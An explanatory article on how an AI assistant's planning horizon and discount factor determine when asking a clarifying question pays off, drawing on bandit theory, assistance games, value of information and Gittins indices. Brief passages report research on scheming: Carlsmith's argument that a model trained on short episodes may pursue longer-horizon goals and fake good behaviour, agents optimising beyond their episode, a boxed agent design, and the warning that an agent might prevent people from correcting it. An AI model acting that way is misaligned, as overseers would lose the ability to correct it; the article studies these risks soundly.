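# How planning horizon governs an assistant's willingness to learn what people want

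## What an assistant's planning horizon is and why it bears on learning preferences

The planning horizon of an AI assistant is how far into the future it counts reward when it chooses an action. Reward is the score a designer attaches to outcomes, and for an assistant it usually represents how well a piece of work suited the person who asked for it. The horizon affects much of what an assistant does, especially how it learns what a person wants. A clarifying question takes the person's time and attention now, while the benefit comes later, partly in the current task and often mostly in future ones. If the assistant gives no weight to those future tasks, it will guess unless the benefit to the current task alone justifies asking.

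Language models mostly guess rather than ask. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked information critical to a good answer. Models ranging from 8 billion to more than 120 billion parameters asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and the bigger models did not clearly do better. Zhang and colleagues blame post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because it mostly rewards direct answers within a single turn. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give the same diagnosis. The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that drew out missing information on over 88% of vague queries, using a reward that counted what a question made possible later in the conversation.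 But the reward also gave immediate credit for each missing fact a question brought out, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the longer horizon and how much from the direct bonus for good questions.

### An example with two styles

Suppose a user gives an assistant a series of similar writing tasks. The user wants either style A (short and plain, say) with probability 0.7 or style B (long and formal) with probability 0.3, and the preference stays the same across tasks. The assistant scores 1 for each task in the right style and 0 for each in the wrong style. It may ask which style the user wants. Asking subtracts 1 from its score, and the user answers truthfully in time for the current task. The assistant can learn the preference only by asking, because the user silently rewrites anything in the wrong style.

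The best guess is style A, which earns 0.7 per task on average. An assistant that knows the answer earns 1, so knowing it adds an average of 0.3 per task. Asking lowers the reward by 1, but the assistant only has to ask once. On the current task alone, asking leaves the assistant 0.7 worse off. Later tasks may make up the difference, depending on how many there are and how much each one counts.

The planning horizon matters when asking a question loses as much value as a whole successful task gains. Many real questions lose less than that, and if the loss is small enough, the benefit of asking outweighs it immediately, whatever the horizon.

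*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores language models in much the same way. A model gets 1 for identifying what the user meant or 0 for getting it wrong, minus deductions for every token it writes and for useless questions. But nothing learned in one dialogue carries over to the next, so a model could do very well on the benchmark without ever asking a question whose benefit appears only across tasks.

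### Bandit problems and regret

The mathematics of giving up reward now to learn something useful for later comes largely from bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms. Each arm has an unknown average reward, which the agent can learn about only by pulling it. Pulling the arm that looks best so far is exploitation, and pulling another to learn more about it is exploration. The difficulty is that the agent cannot do both with the same pull.

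Regret measures how well an agent handles this. It is the reward lost by comparison with always having chosen the best arm. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, write it as

$$\bar{R}(t) = \sum_k (\mu^* - \mu_k)\, T_k(t),$$

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, μ_k that of arm k, and T_k(t) the number of times the agent has pulled arm k by step t. Take the two styles as arms. If the user wants B and the assistant keeps writing in A, regret rises by 1 per task and stands at 20 after twenty tasks. Averaged over both possible users, always guessing A costs 0.3 per task, for as long as the work lasts. Good bandit strategies hold the growth of regret to the logarithm of the number of steps, and as Chan and colleagues note, no strategy beats logarithmic growth for every possible set of arms.

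The two-style example leaves out learning by trial. If the assistant saw its reward after each task, one attempt at style A would show which style the person prefers, without giving up reward. Real feedback is noisier (people praise drafts they would not have chosen), so telling two options apart can take many tries, some of which bring lower reward. The Gittins index, a standard tool of bandit theory, measures what such a try is worth.

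### The discount factor and the effective horizon

The usual way to give an agent a planning horizon is to multiply each future reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. The agent then maximises

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ near 0 the agent is short-sighted, and with γ near 1 it gives later rewards almost full weight. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when a task has no fixed end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. One can also read γ as the chance that another task will follow the current one.

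The weights 1, γ, γ², and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, the number of full-weight steps that would have the same total weight. It is 1 step at γ = 0, where only the present step counts, about 3.3 steps at γ = 0.7, 10 at γ = 0.9, and 100 at γ = 0.99.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight on a reward ten steps away | Steps that hold 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
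| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 299 |

An agent with an effective horizon of ten (γ = 0.9) still places about 35% of its total weight on steps after the tenth. The last column of the table uses a different definition of effective horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight (here 5%). For the larger values of γ, this number is about three times as large as 1/(1−γ), which is what "effective horizon" always means here.

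When γ is near 1, small changes in it greatly change the horizon and can alter how an agent gathers information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two simulated agents, one that plans only for reward and one that also values reducing its own uncertainty. At γ = 0.9 they behaved identically, making about two observations in a bandit task and about six in a diagnosis task. At γ = 0.99 the uncertainty-reducing agent had a higher success rate, by 22 percentage points in the bandit task and 7 in the diagnosis task. The paper attributes the identical behavior at 0.9 to heavy discounting, which cut the horizon below the number of observations needed to tell the possibilities apart, so the bonus for information had no effect. In a third task, with only one kind of observation, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ. The 0.99 threshold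 is therefore specific to those small environments, and an assistant that can settle a matter with one question may not need γ to be nearly that high.

### The assistance game

A bandit problem has one player. An assistance game has two, a person and an assistant, who share a single reward function that the assistant does not fully know. In the form that Laidlaw and colleagues give, it consists of

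- a set of states, such as the contents of a document and the conversation so far;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant;
- a hidden parameter θ, which encodes what the person wants and which only the person observes;
- a reward R that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, and that both players receive;
- a discount factor γ.

A starting distribution over states and θ, and a rule for how actions change the state, complete the definition. The two players together try to maximise the expected value of

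$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta).$$

In the two-style example, θ is either A or B, and the assistant can write in A, write in B, or ask. The shared reward includes a penalty for asking. No term in the sum rewards learning itself, so a question has value only because knowing θ lets the assistant get more reward in later terms. The discount factor determines how much those terms count.

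Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) introduced an early version, the "hidden-goal Markov decision process", in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. Their assistant watches someone pursue an unstated goal, such as finding a folder on a computer, and offers shortcuts. Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, whose behavior is fixed. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. This gives the person a reason to teach, because an action that earns less reward can be worth taking if it shows the assistant more about θ. Both versions assume that the person already knows what they want, an assumption that Chan and colleagues drop.

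Fern and colleagues also show where a long horizon is unnecessary. In a restricted version of their model, the assistant offers help at every step, the person accepts whatever is useful, and a wrong offer does no harm. A short-sighted assistant that always makes the offer most likely to succeed right now does nearly as well as possible. Its expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the goals, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two goals with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is about 0.88, so on average the assistant makes less than one bad offer before the person reaches the goal. It learns by watching, which doesn't require giving up any immediate help. The planning horizon starts to matter when getting information does require such a sacrifice. Fern and colleagues left questions out of their experiments and expected that an assistant able to ask them would need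 a small amount of look-ahead.

### Training horizon, planning horizon and deployment length

People use the word "horizon" for at least three lengths. The training horizon is the stretch of interaction over which reward is credited to an action during training. The planning horizon is how far ahead the trained assistant counts reward when it acts. Deployment length is the number of tasks the assistant will do for a person or group. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses "horizon" alone to mean something close to deployment length, the number of stages a course of action will run for.

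Suppose a company trains an assistant on separate conversations, each rated at the end, then gives it a memory and sells it to someone who uses it for two hundred tasks. The training horizon is one conversation and the deployment length is two hundred tasks. We can't infer the assistant's planning horizon from either number, only from how it behaves.

An assistant does worse when it plans for fewer or more tasks than it will actually get. With the two-style user, an assistant that treats every task as its last writes in style A two hundred times. If the user wanted B, it earns nothing, whereas asking once would have left it with 199. An assistant that plans for two hundred tasks asks at the start, and if it loses its user after one task, it has given up 1 for an answer worth 0.3.

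*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes deployment length part of the assistance game. The person and the assistant play for T rounds, and the preference may change from round to round. The paper gives learning methods whose regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as the square root of T if the two players share a code at the outset. Regret here is the shortfall from about 63% of what the best joint policy would earn, because a better guarantee is computationally out of reach under a standard assumption. Both rates are slower than T, so the bound on regret per round shrinks as the deployment gets longer. The model has no discount factor, so every round counts in full.

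A short training horizon does not guarantee a short planning horizon. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. Training never penalises this model for ignoring what happens in the eleventh minute. It could still learn the goal of collecting gold coins over all time, because that goal may score just as well within the ten minutes. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has never selected for consequences a trillion years away but has still produced some people who plan for them. How often the two horizons differ in practice is an empirical question that the argument does not answer.

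### What "myopic" means

A myopic agent counts only the reward of the current step. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) equate this with a discount factor of γ = 0, or an effective horizon of 1. They define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could act on. Other authors use "myopic" with steps of very different sizes, and the size of the step determines whether a myopic assistant ever asks anything.

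If a step is a turn, the assistant gains nothing from asking a question unless the question itself is rewarded, because the better answer comes one turn later. If a step is a task, the assistant asks whenever the benefit within that task outweighs the burden of asking, which it does not in the two-style example. If a step is an episode containing many tasks, the assistant may ask quite freely early on. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that is myopic in this last sense. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. It maximises reward for the current episode only, which is meant to make it safe because power in the outside world would bring it no reward. The design still allows the agent to plan far ahead inside the room.

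Training can teach a model to optimise beyond the episode its developer defined. Carlsmith separates the "intuitive" episode, which is whatever unit a developer chooses to call an episode, such as one chat or one game, from the "incentivized" episode, the span over which training pushes the model to optimise. He illustrates the difference with an agent that each day either takes 1 reward for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate incentivized episode, training should teach the agent to take the 1. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran tests of this kind on simple agents in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A basic policy-gradient method, which reinforces whatever earned reward within the episode, learned to take the immediate reward. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes learned to give instead,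 even though it was set to ignore all reward after the current day. Adding an outer loop that selected among several learning agents could have the same effect. A developer who calls an assistant myopic because each conversation is its own episode is therefore making a claim about the whole training procedure, including any outer loops.

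## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking when it adds more reward to the work ahead than it costs the person now. Let g be the average gain per task from knowing the answer, c the cost of the question, and H the number of tasks the answer will inform, each weighted by how much it counts. The assistant should ask when

$$g \times H > c.$$

In the two-style example, g is 0.3 and c is 1. If every task counts equally, H is just the number of tasks, and the assistant should ask if at least four remain: three would return only 0.9, and four return 1.2. If the work has no fixed end and the assistant discounts it by γ, H is the effective horizon, and the condition becomes

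$$\frac{0.3}{1-\gamma} > 1, \quad \text{which means} \quad \gamma > 0.7.$$

For other costs the threshold is γ > 1 − g/c.

| Cost of the question | Fewest equally weighted tasks that justify it | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | no minimum |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 34 | 0.97 |

The assistant's uncertainty matters as much as the cost. If the assistant were 90% sure that the user wants style A, knowing for certain would gain only 0.1 per task, so a question costing 1 would be worth asking only if there were at least eleven tasks. At even odds, three tasks would be enough.

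These figures assume that the current task benefits from the answer and counts in full. If each turn is scored alone, as in single-turn training, the benefit comes too late to count, so H is zero and the assistant won't ask even if the question costs 0.01.

### What an answer is worth

The gain per task is what decision theorists call the value of information. The best-known result about it is I. J. Good's theorem of 1967, whose proof Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out. Good imagined an agent who is about to choose an act and can first make a free observation. An agent who skips the observation must pick one act to cover every possible result, while an agent who looks can pick the best act for each result. Write f(j,k) for what act j contributes to expected utility if the result is k. Then

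$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

With the two styles, the left side is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, because the assistant writes in whichever style the user names. The right side is 0.7, the larger of 0.7 and 0.3, so the difference is 0.3, as before. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result.

Torsell shows that several people reached this idea before Good, including Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson's 1931 version is the closest to an assistant's problem. She added up a person's expected gains over a series of bets and compared the totals with more and with less information.

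Asking a question has a cost, unlike the observation Good considered. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which Good acknowledged as an influence, dealt with the value of sample information, meaning what an agent expects to gain from an imperfect observation. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) applies that idea to an agent that must incur a cost to see its reward. The agent should look when the expected value of the sample exceeds that cost.

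Imperfect answers can be worth much less than perfect ones. Suppose the user names the wrong style one time in ten, perhaps after misreading the question. The gain drops from 0.3 to 0.2 per task, and the assistant needs six tasks instead of four to justify asking. If the user is wrong three times in ten, the answer is worth nothing, because the assistant should consider A and B equally likely after hearing "B".

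Good's theorem also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible decision theories for such agents. An agent has imprecise beliefs if, for example, it can say only that the chance of A is between 50% and 90%.

An answer that would not change what the assistant does has no value, so even an endless horizon cannot justify asking for it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can matter by authorizing an action. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks to test whether language models ask for the facts that matter. An operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, and a solver calculates how much a plan could lose if the agent doesn't know each one. In a candy-blending task, the true price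 of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best blend the same, so asking about it gains nothing, whereas the price of maltose changes the blend. Four frontier models were only slightly better than indiscriminate, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that did not.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In one of these tasks, a vehicle must return to the depot early. Not knowing this can make the plan 35% worse if the agent has only its records, but less than 1% worse if it knows everything else. A 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference alone but is worth 14% once the agent knows the other facts. So the agent can't simply add the values of separate questions. Tang and colleagues score only one day's plan, so their figures don't reflect that the ride limit, unlike the early return,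 is a standing rule that would be useful again the next day.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure that a language model can follow. The model assigns probabilities to the things a user might want, simulates the replies to each candidate question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each reply. It then asks the question with the largest gain after costs, or acts if no question would gain more than it costs. The procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it can still ask too much. In a guessing game at the highest question cost, it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, and the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

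The procedure counts only how much an answer helps with the task at hand. In one test, the assistant sees five of a user's past flight choices and has to predict a sixth. For someone who flies every month, the same answer would help many times, so the assistant should multiply the gain by H before comparing it with the cost.

### How many tasks an answer will inform

An assistant with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon H of 100 tasks, but few answers stay useful that long, partly because the user may leave. The combined discount factor is γ times the chance that another task follows each one. If that chance is 0.9, the combined factor is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and H falls from 100 to about 9.2. Even with γ = 1, H would be only 10. If the chance is 0.7 or lower, the two-style question isn't worth asking at any γ. A designer who has already lowered γ because users leave should not multiply it by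 this chance as well.

Preferences change too. Suppose that before each new task there is a 10% chance that the user's preference is redrawn at the original 70/30 odds. If the assistant notices when this happens, it can discard the old answer, and the factor becomes 0.891 × 0.9 = 0.80, for an H of about 5. If it doesn't notice, it keeps using an answer that becomes less reliable with each task. Someone who said "B" twelve tasks ago is now more likely to want A than B. This lowers H to about 3.8, which is barely enough to justify the question.

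Information about a passing preference soon goes stale, which is a reason to ask about lasting preferences first. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) found that Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each option with the estimated probability that it is best, can do badly in changing environments because it doesn't account for how quickly information goes stale. Their alternative, predictive sampling, gives less priority to short-lived information and outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated.

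If the assistant's memory resets every three tasks, an answer can inform at most three tasks, however patient the assistant is. Such an answer is worth 0.9, so the assistant should never ask. Less regular forgetting has a similar effect. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows a user who mentions her loyalty to a cosmetics brand once, in the fourth session, and afterwards mentions other people's favorite brands. Two memory systems still had the right brand at session eight, but a memory that the model keeps and rewrites as text later lost it.

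| Situation (γ = 0.99 throughout) | H | Worth of the answer | Ask at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work continues indefinitely | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| 10% chance after each task that the user leaves | 9.2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| The same, and a 10% chance of a noticed change in preference | 5.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| The same, but changes are silent | 3.8 | 1.1 | Barely |
| Memory resets every three tasks, user stays | 3.0 | 0.9 | No |

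An assistant that has stored an answer must also choose whether to use it, check it or ask again. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on this choice in 70 scenarios. The models recognized cases that called for checking more often than cases that called for asking the user, under all 12 ways of labeling the cases. Only three of the 12 differences were statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that models ask too rarely here.

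If one answer serves many users, H counts the tasks of all of them. A question about a company's house style might inform twenty people's next documents, which makes it worth 6 even if the assistant never works for any of them again. Health economists make the same calculation for medical research. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* multiplies the value of information per patient by the number of patients affected, an estimated 1.6 million in sub-Saharan Africa, and compares the total with the cost of research. Analysts largely have to guess how long the information will stay relevant. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* reports that they have used anything from 5 to 15 years, and recommends testing how much the result depends on the choice. Whoever sets an assistant's H should probably test different values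 too.

Counting the benefit to everyone raises two problems. First, the users must share the preference, and one person's taste in prose is a poor guide to a stranger's. Second, the person who answers bears the whole burden while others get most of the benefit, so a question worth 6 to the company can still leave the employee who answers it worse off.

### When to ask

If all tasks matter equally and the assistant learns nothing in the meantime, waiting to ask makes the answer less valuable. With ten equally weighted tasks ahead, asking at the start gives a net gain of 2, asking before the second task gives 1.7, and by the eighth task asking is no longer worthwhile. Krueger and colleagues make the general argument for an agent that incurs a penalty each time it looks. If the agent doesn't look now, it faces the same decision next time with less time left to use the answer, so it should do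 all its looking first and then stop.

With discounting and no fixed end, the time left never shrinks, but the assistant should still either ask immediately or not ask at all. Delaying the question by one task gives up 0.3 and postpones a cost of 1, which saves 1−γ. The saving is larger than the loss only if γ is below 0.7, and in that case the assistant shouldn't ask at all.

This does not hold for an agent judged on its undiscounted average reward over an endless run. Asking today and asking after a thousand tasks both give an average of 1, so the agent has no reason to ask today, or on any later day. If it puts the question off forever, its average is 0.7, even though no single delay lowers it. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, writes that "Immortal agents are lazy". *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has an example in which an agent that works for *k* days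 can then take *k*² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 and rests for 100. An agent with a longer life stops working later, and one that lives forever never stops, so it gets no reward.

An agent that maximizes average reward will accept almost any short-term loss to gain information, but it has no preference about when it learns. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) studies a decision-maker who learns how cases turn out only by accepting some of them. With discounting, the best policy eventually stops accepting cases if the results look poor enough. Under average reward, it never stops entirely, because any short-term loss from learning vanishes in the long run. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to fix the indifference to timing by breaking ties between policies according to their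 extra reward early on. This favors asking at once, as does any γ slightly below 1.

Waiting to ask can be better when a more important task is coming. Suppose the right style adds only 0.05 to today's task, a throwaway note, but adds 3 to tomorrow's, a report. With γ = 0.9, the net value of asking now is 0.05 + 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.75, and that of asking tomorrow is 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.80. The difference is small and depends on today's task hardly mattering. If today's gain were the usual 0.3, the assistant should ask today, however important the report. There is a much stronger reason to wait if the assistant's memory resets overnight, because an answer obtained today would be useless for the report. The same is true if interruptions are capped, as *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) does for its agents, because a question about the note may use up the one needed for the report.

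Within a long task, clarification usually becomes less useful the longer the assistant waits to ask, because the assistant builds on whatever it assumed. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of clarification at different points in tasks with hundreds of actions. Learning the goal lost nearly all its value by 10% of the way through the task. Learning about missing inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, clarification of any type left the agent worse off than never asking.

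The person may also volunteer the preference later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, call this a delayed specification game. The person reveals the true objective at some random time, and the assistant has no way to learn it before then. Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy balances reward under the average of the possible objectives until the revelation with the ability to do well at whichever objective proves to be the true one. Their example is an Uber driver with no passenger yet, who waits where many likely pickups are close. A writing assistant might draft an outline that suits both styles.

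If the revelation comes with a fixed probability p at each step, they show that the assistant can treat the waiting period as an ordinary planning problem with discount factor (1−p)γ. Their assistant can't ask questions, but the same factor applies to one that can, because an answer is useful only until the person would have given it anyway:

$$H = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, H is 9.2, the same as with a 10% chance of the user leaving. With p = 0.3, H is about 3.3, and the two-style question is no longer worth asking. In the model, the timing of the revelation does not depend on what the assistant does. Turner and colleagues warn that in practice an agent might preserve its abilities by preventing people from correcting it.

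### When feedback is free

Set p to 1 and H is 1, whatever the value of γ. This is the most important limit on the idea that a longer horizon makes an assistant readier to ask. If the user's reaction to the first task reveals the preference at no cost, a question saves only the possible mistake on that first task, worth 0.3 on average. An assistant that expects two hundred tasks should still guess. The planning horizon matters only where learning has a cost that acting does not already cover. (A mistake on the first task may of course be serious, but then the question is worth asking for that task alone.)

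The best evidence on how often ordinary work teaches an assistant enough comes from contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some features of each case before choosing an arm. A greedy agent always picks the arm that looks best for the current case and never explores. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that with two arms, greedy choice can hold regret to the order of log T over T cases, the best rate any method can achieve. The main condition is "covariate diversity", which requires that, whatever the agent currently believes, each arm looks best for some share of the cases and those cases vary in every feature. The agent then keeps using both arms without trying to, its estimates of both improve steadily, and its expected loss on case t shrinks roughly as 1/t.

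For an assistant, this would mean tasks varied enough that style A seems right for some and style B for others, with a visible reaction to each. Many real datasets seem varied enough. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and others in which the greedy method beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens the theory by showing that when the data are diverse, greedy choice nearly matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

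*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that greedy choice succeeds where a problem is "self-identifiable", but that any reasonable algorithm would succeed there too. Self-identifiable roughly means that using a wrong option long enough shows that it is wrong. The two-style example has this property if the user reacts openly, because rejecting a draft in style A implies that the user wants B, but not if the user silently rewrites bad drafts.

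Without enough diversity, or with more than two arms, a greedy agent may still find the best option, but a few unlucky reactions to a good option can also make it stop choosing that option permanently. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of cases. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy and runs a statistical test on the cases and rewards so far. If the test indicates that some arm's sample is not varied enough, it switches to deliberate exploration. An assistant could use a similar test to decide when to start asking questions, provided it sees how people received its work.

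## Using the Gittins index when preferences are learned by trying things

A greedy assistant can give up a good style because of a few unlucky reactions, and it has no way to judge how many bad reactions to tolerate. For one class of problems, the Gittins index determines exactly how many, and that number depends on the planning horizon.

We can treat each way of serving the user, such as a writing style, as an arm. Using a style for one task is one pull, which earns 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not. In the earlier two-style example, one visible reaction settled which style the user wanted. Now suppose that no style works every time. Short, plain writing might satisfy the user on 60% of tasks, for reasons the assistant can't see. The assistant then has to try a style several times and see the user's reactions to tell a good style from a bad one.

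### The index and the theorem

The index of an arm is the best average reward per task that the agent can expect from it, if the agent may stop using it whenever it likes:

$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\right]}.$$

The numerator is the discounted reward until the agent stops, and the denominator is the discounted time over the same period. The stopping time τ is a rule for when to give up, such as "at the first failure", and it can use only what the agent has seen so far. The supremum (sup) means that the index uses the best such rule. Because the agent can quit an arm that turns out badly and keep one that turns out well, the index is never lower than the arm's expected reward on the next task.

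An arm's Gittins index is also equivalent to a sure payment. Suppose the agent's only other option pays a known amount every time. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* shows that the agent is indifferent about which to start with exactly when that amount equals the index. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) draw from this the general advice to compare each uncertain option with a certain option of equal worth.

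John Gittins and D. M. Jones published the central result in 1974, and Gittins developed it in 1979. To get the most expected discounted reward, the agent should always play the arm with the highest index. The theorem needs three conditions:

- the arms are independent, so the results of one tell the agent nothing about another;
- the agent plays one arm at a time, and the other arms stay exactly as they were;
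- the problem has no end, and the agent discounts geometrically, by the same γ at every step.

The theorem greatly reduces computation because the agent can rate each arm without considering the others. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives formulas for the number of calculations. For three arms and a hundred steps, solving the whole problem directly takes about 1.1 billion calculations, while the index takes 4,851. One table of indices works for any number of arms, and new arms can join partway through, so an assistant could add a new style without recalculating anything.

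*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives an intuitive proof that always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. Roughly, a casino charges a gambler a price for every pull of an arm, and he can stop at any time. The fair price is the most he would pay per pull to start playing, and it equals the arm's index. If bad results make the price seem too high, the casino lowers it just enough to keep him playing, so an arm's price never rises. Now give him several arms, each with its own price. No strategy has an expected profit, so his expected reward is at most what he expects to pay. If he always plays the arm with the highest index, he breaks even on average. He also pays the highest prices first, which makes his total discounted payments as large as possible, so no other strategy can earn more.

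Geometric discounting matters here because setting an arm aside for ten tasks shrinks all its later rewards and prices by the same factor, so the arm's fair price is the same when the gambler comes back to it. Under other kinds of discounting, or with a fixed end date, waiting can change the fair price.

### Working out an index by hand

We assume that the success rate of a style the assistant has never tried is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After s successes and f failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (s+1)/(s+f+2). For now, we ignore discounting and count the tasks that remain.

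With one task left, the index is just the expected reward, 1/2.

With two tasks left, the best plan is to try the style once and use it again only if it worked. The first attempt earns 1/2 on average. The second happens half the time and succeeds with probability 2/3, which adds 1/3 for a total of 5/6. The plan uses 1.5 tasks on average, so the index is (5/6)/(3/2) = 5/9, or about 0.556.

With three tasks left, the best plan is to stop at the first failure. The expected reward is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12 and the expected number of tasks is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, so the index is their ratio, 13/22, or about 0.591. Continuing after a success and then a failure would lower the ratio to 7/12, or about 0.583.

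Suppose the assistant already has a style that satisfies the user 60% of the time. With three tasks or fewer left, the untried style's index is below 0.6, so the assistant never tries it, even though there is a 40% chance that it is better. Over three tasks, sticking with the known style satisfies the user 1.8 times on average, compared with 1.783 for trying the new one first. With four tasks left, the new style's index is 77/125, or 0.616, and trying it first satisfies the user 2.433 times on average, compared with 2.4 for the known style. If the work has no fixed end and the assistant discounts future tasks, it starts trying the new style at a discount factor γ just under 0.7, which is an effective horizon of a little over three tasks.

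Refusing to try the new style is right if only three tasks remain. But an assistant that will do two hundred tasks and looks only three ahead each time will never try the new style, and it can lose a lot as a result. Knowing the new style's success rate would be worth 0.08 per task on average, or 16 over the deployment. Trial and error can capture much of that, but not all, because learning uses up tasks.

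### How a longer horizon changes the index

For longer horizons the calculation needs a computer. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) sets it out for yes/no rewards. Choose a price λ per task, and let a be the number of successes and n the number of tries, counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure at the start to represent the uniform prior. The value of being allowed to continue is

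$$V(a,n) = \max\left\{0,\; \tfrac{a}{n} - \lambda + \gamma\left[\tfrac{a}{n}V(a+1,n+1) + \left(1-\tfrac{a}{n}\right)V(a,n+1)\right]\right\}.$$

The program works backwards from a distant last step, and the index is the price at which continuing only just breaks even.

The table below shows the index of a new style before any attempt and after one or two failures. The values for one to three tasks come from hand calculation, those for γ = 0.9 from Weber, and the rest from Villar and colleagues.

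| Planning horizon | Never tried | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task left | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 tasks left | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 3 tasks left | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 40 tasks left | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 80 tasks left | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| γ = 0.9, no end | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| γ = 0.99, no end | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

At γ = 0.99 the untried style is worth 0.87 per task, although its expected reward is only 0.5. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.37 per task for the chance to find something better.

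A longer horizon also makes the assistant tolerate more early failures. When the known style works 60% of the time, an assistant with γ = 0.9 tries the new style but drops it if the first attempt fails. With γ = 0.99, or with 40 tasks left, it tries again after one failure and drops the style if the second attempt also fails.

The planning horizon can determine which of two styles an assistant chooses, even when it has already tried both. Suppose one style has worked in one of three attempts and another in five of ten. The second has the better record, but the assistant knows much less about the first. At γ = 0.99, the first style has the higher index, 0.67 against 0.65. It is still ahead with 80 tasks left. With 40 left, the second style is ahead by less than 0.001, and with one left it leads 0.5 to 0.4. Two assistants with identical records of the same user can therefore make opposite choices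 and both be right, if their horizons differ.

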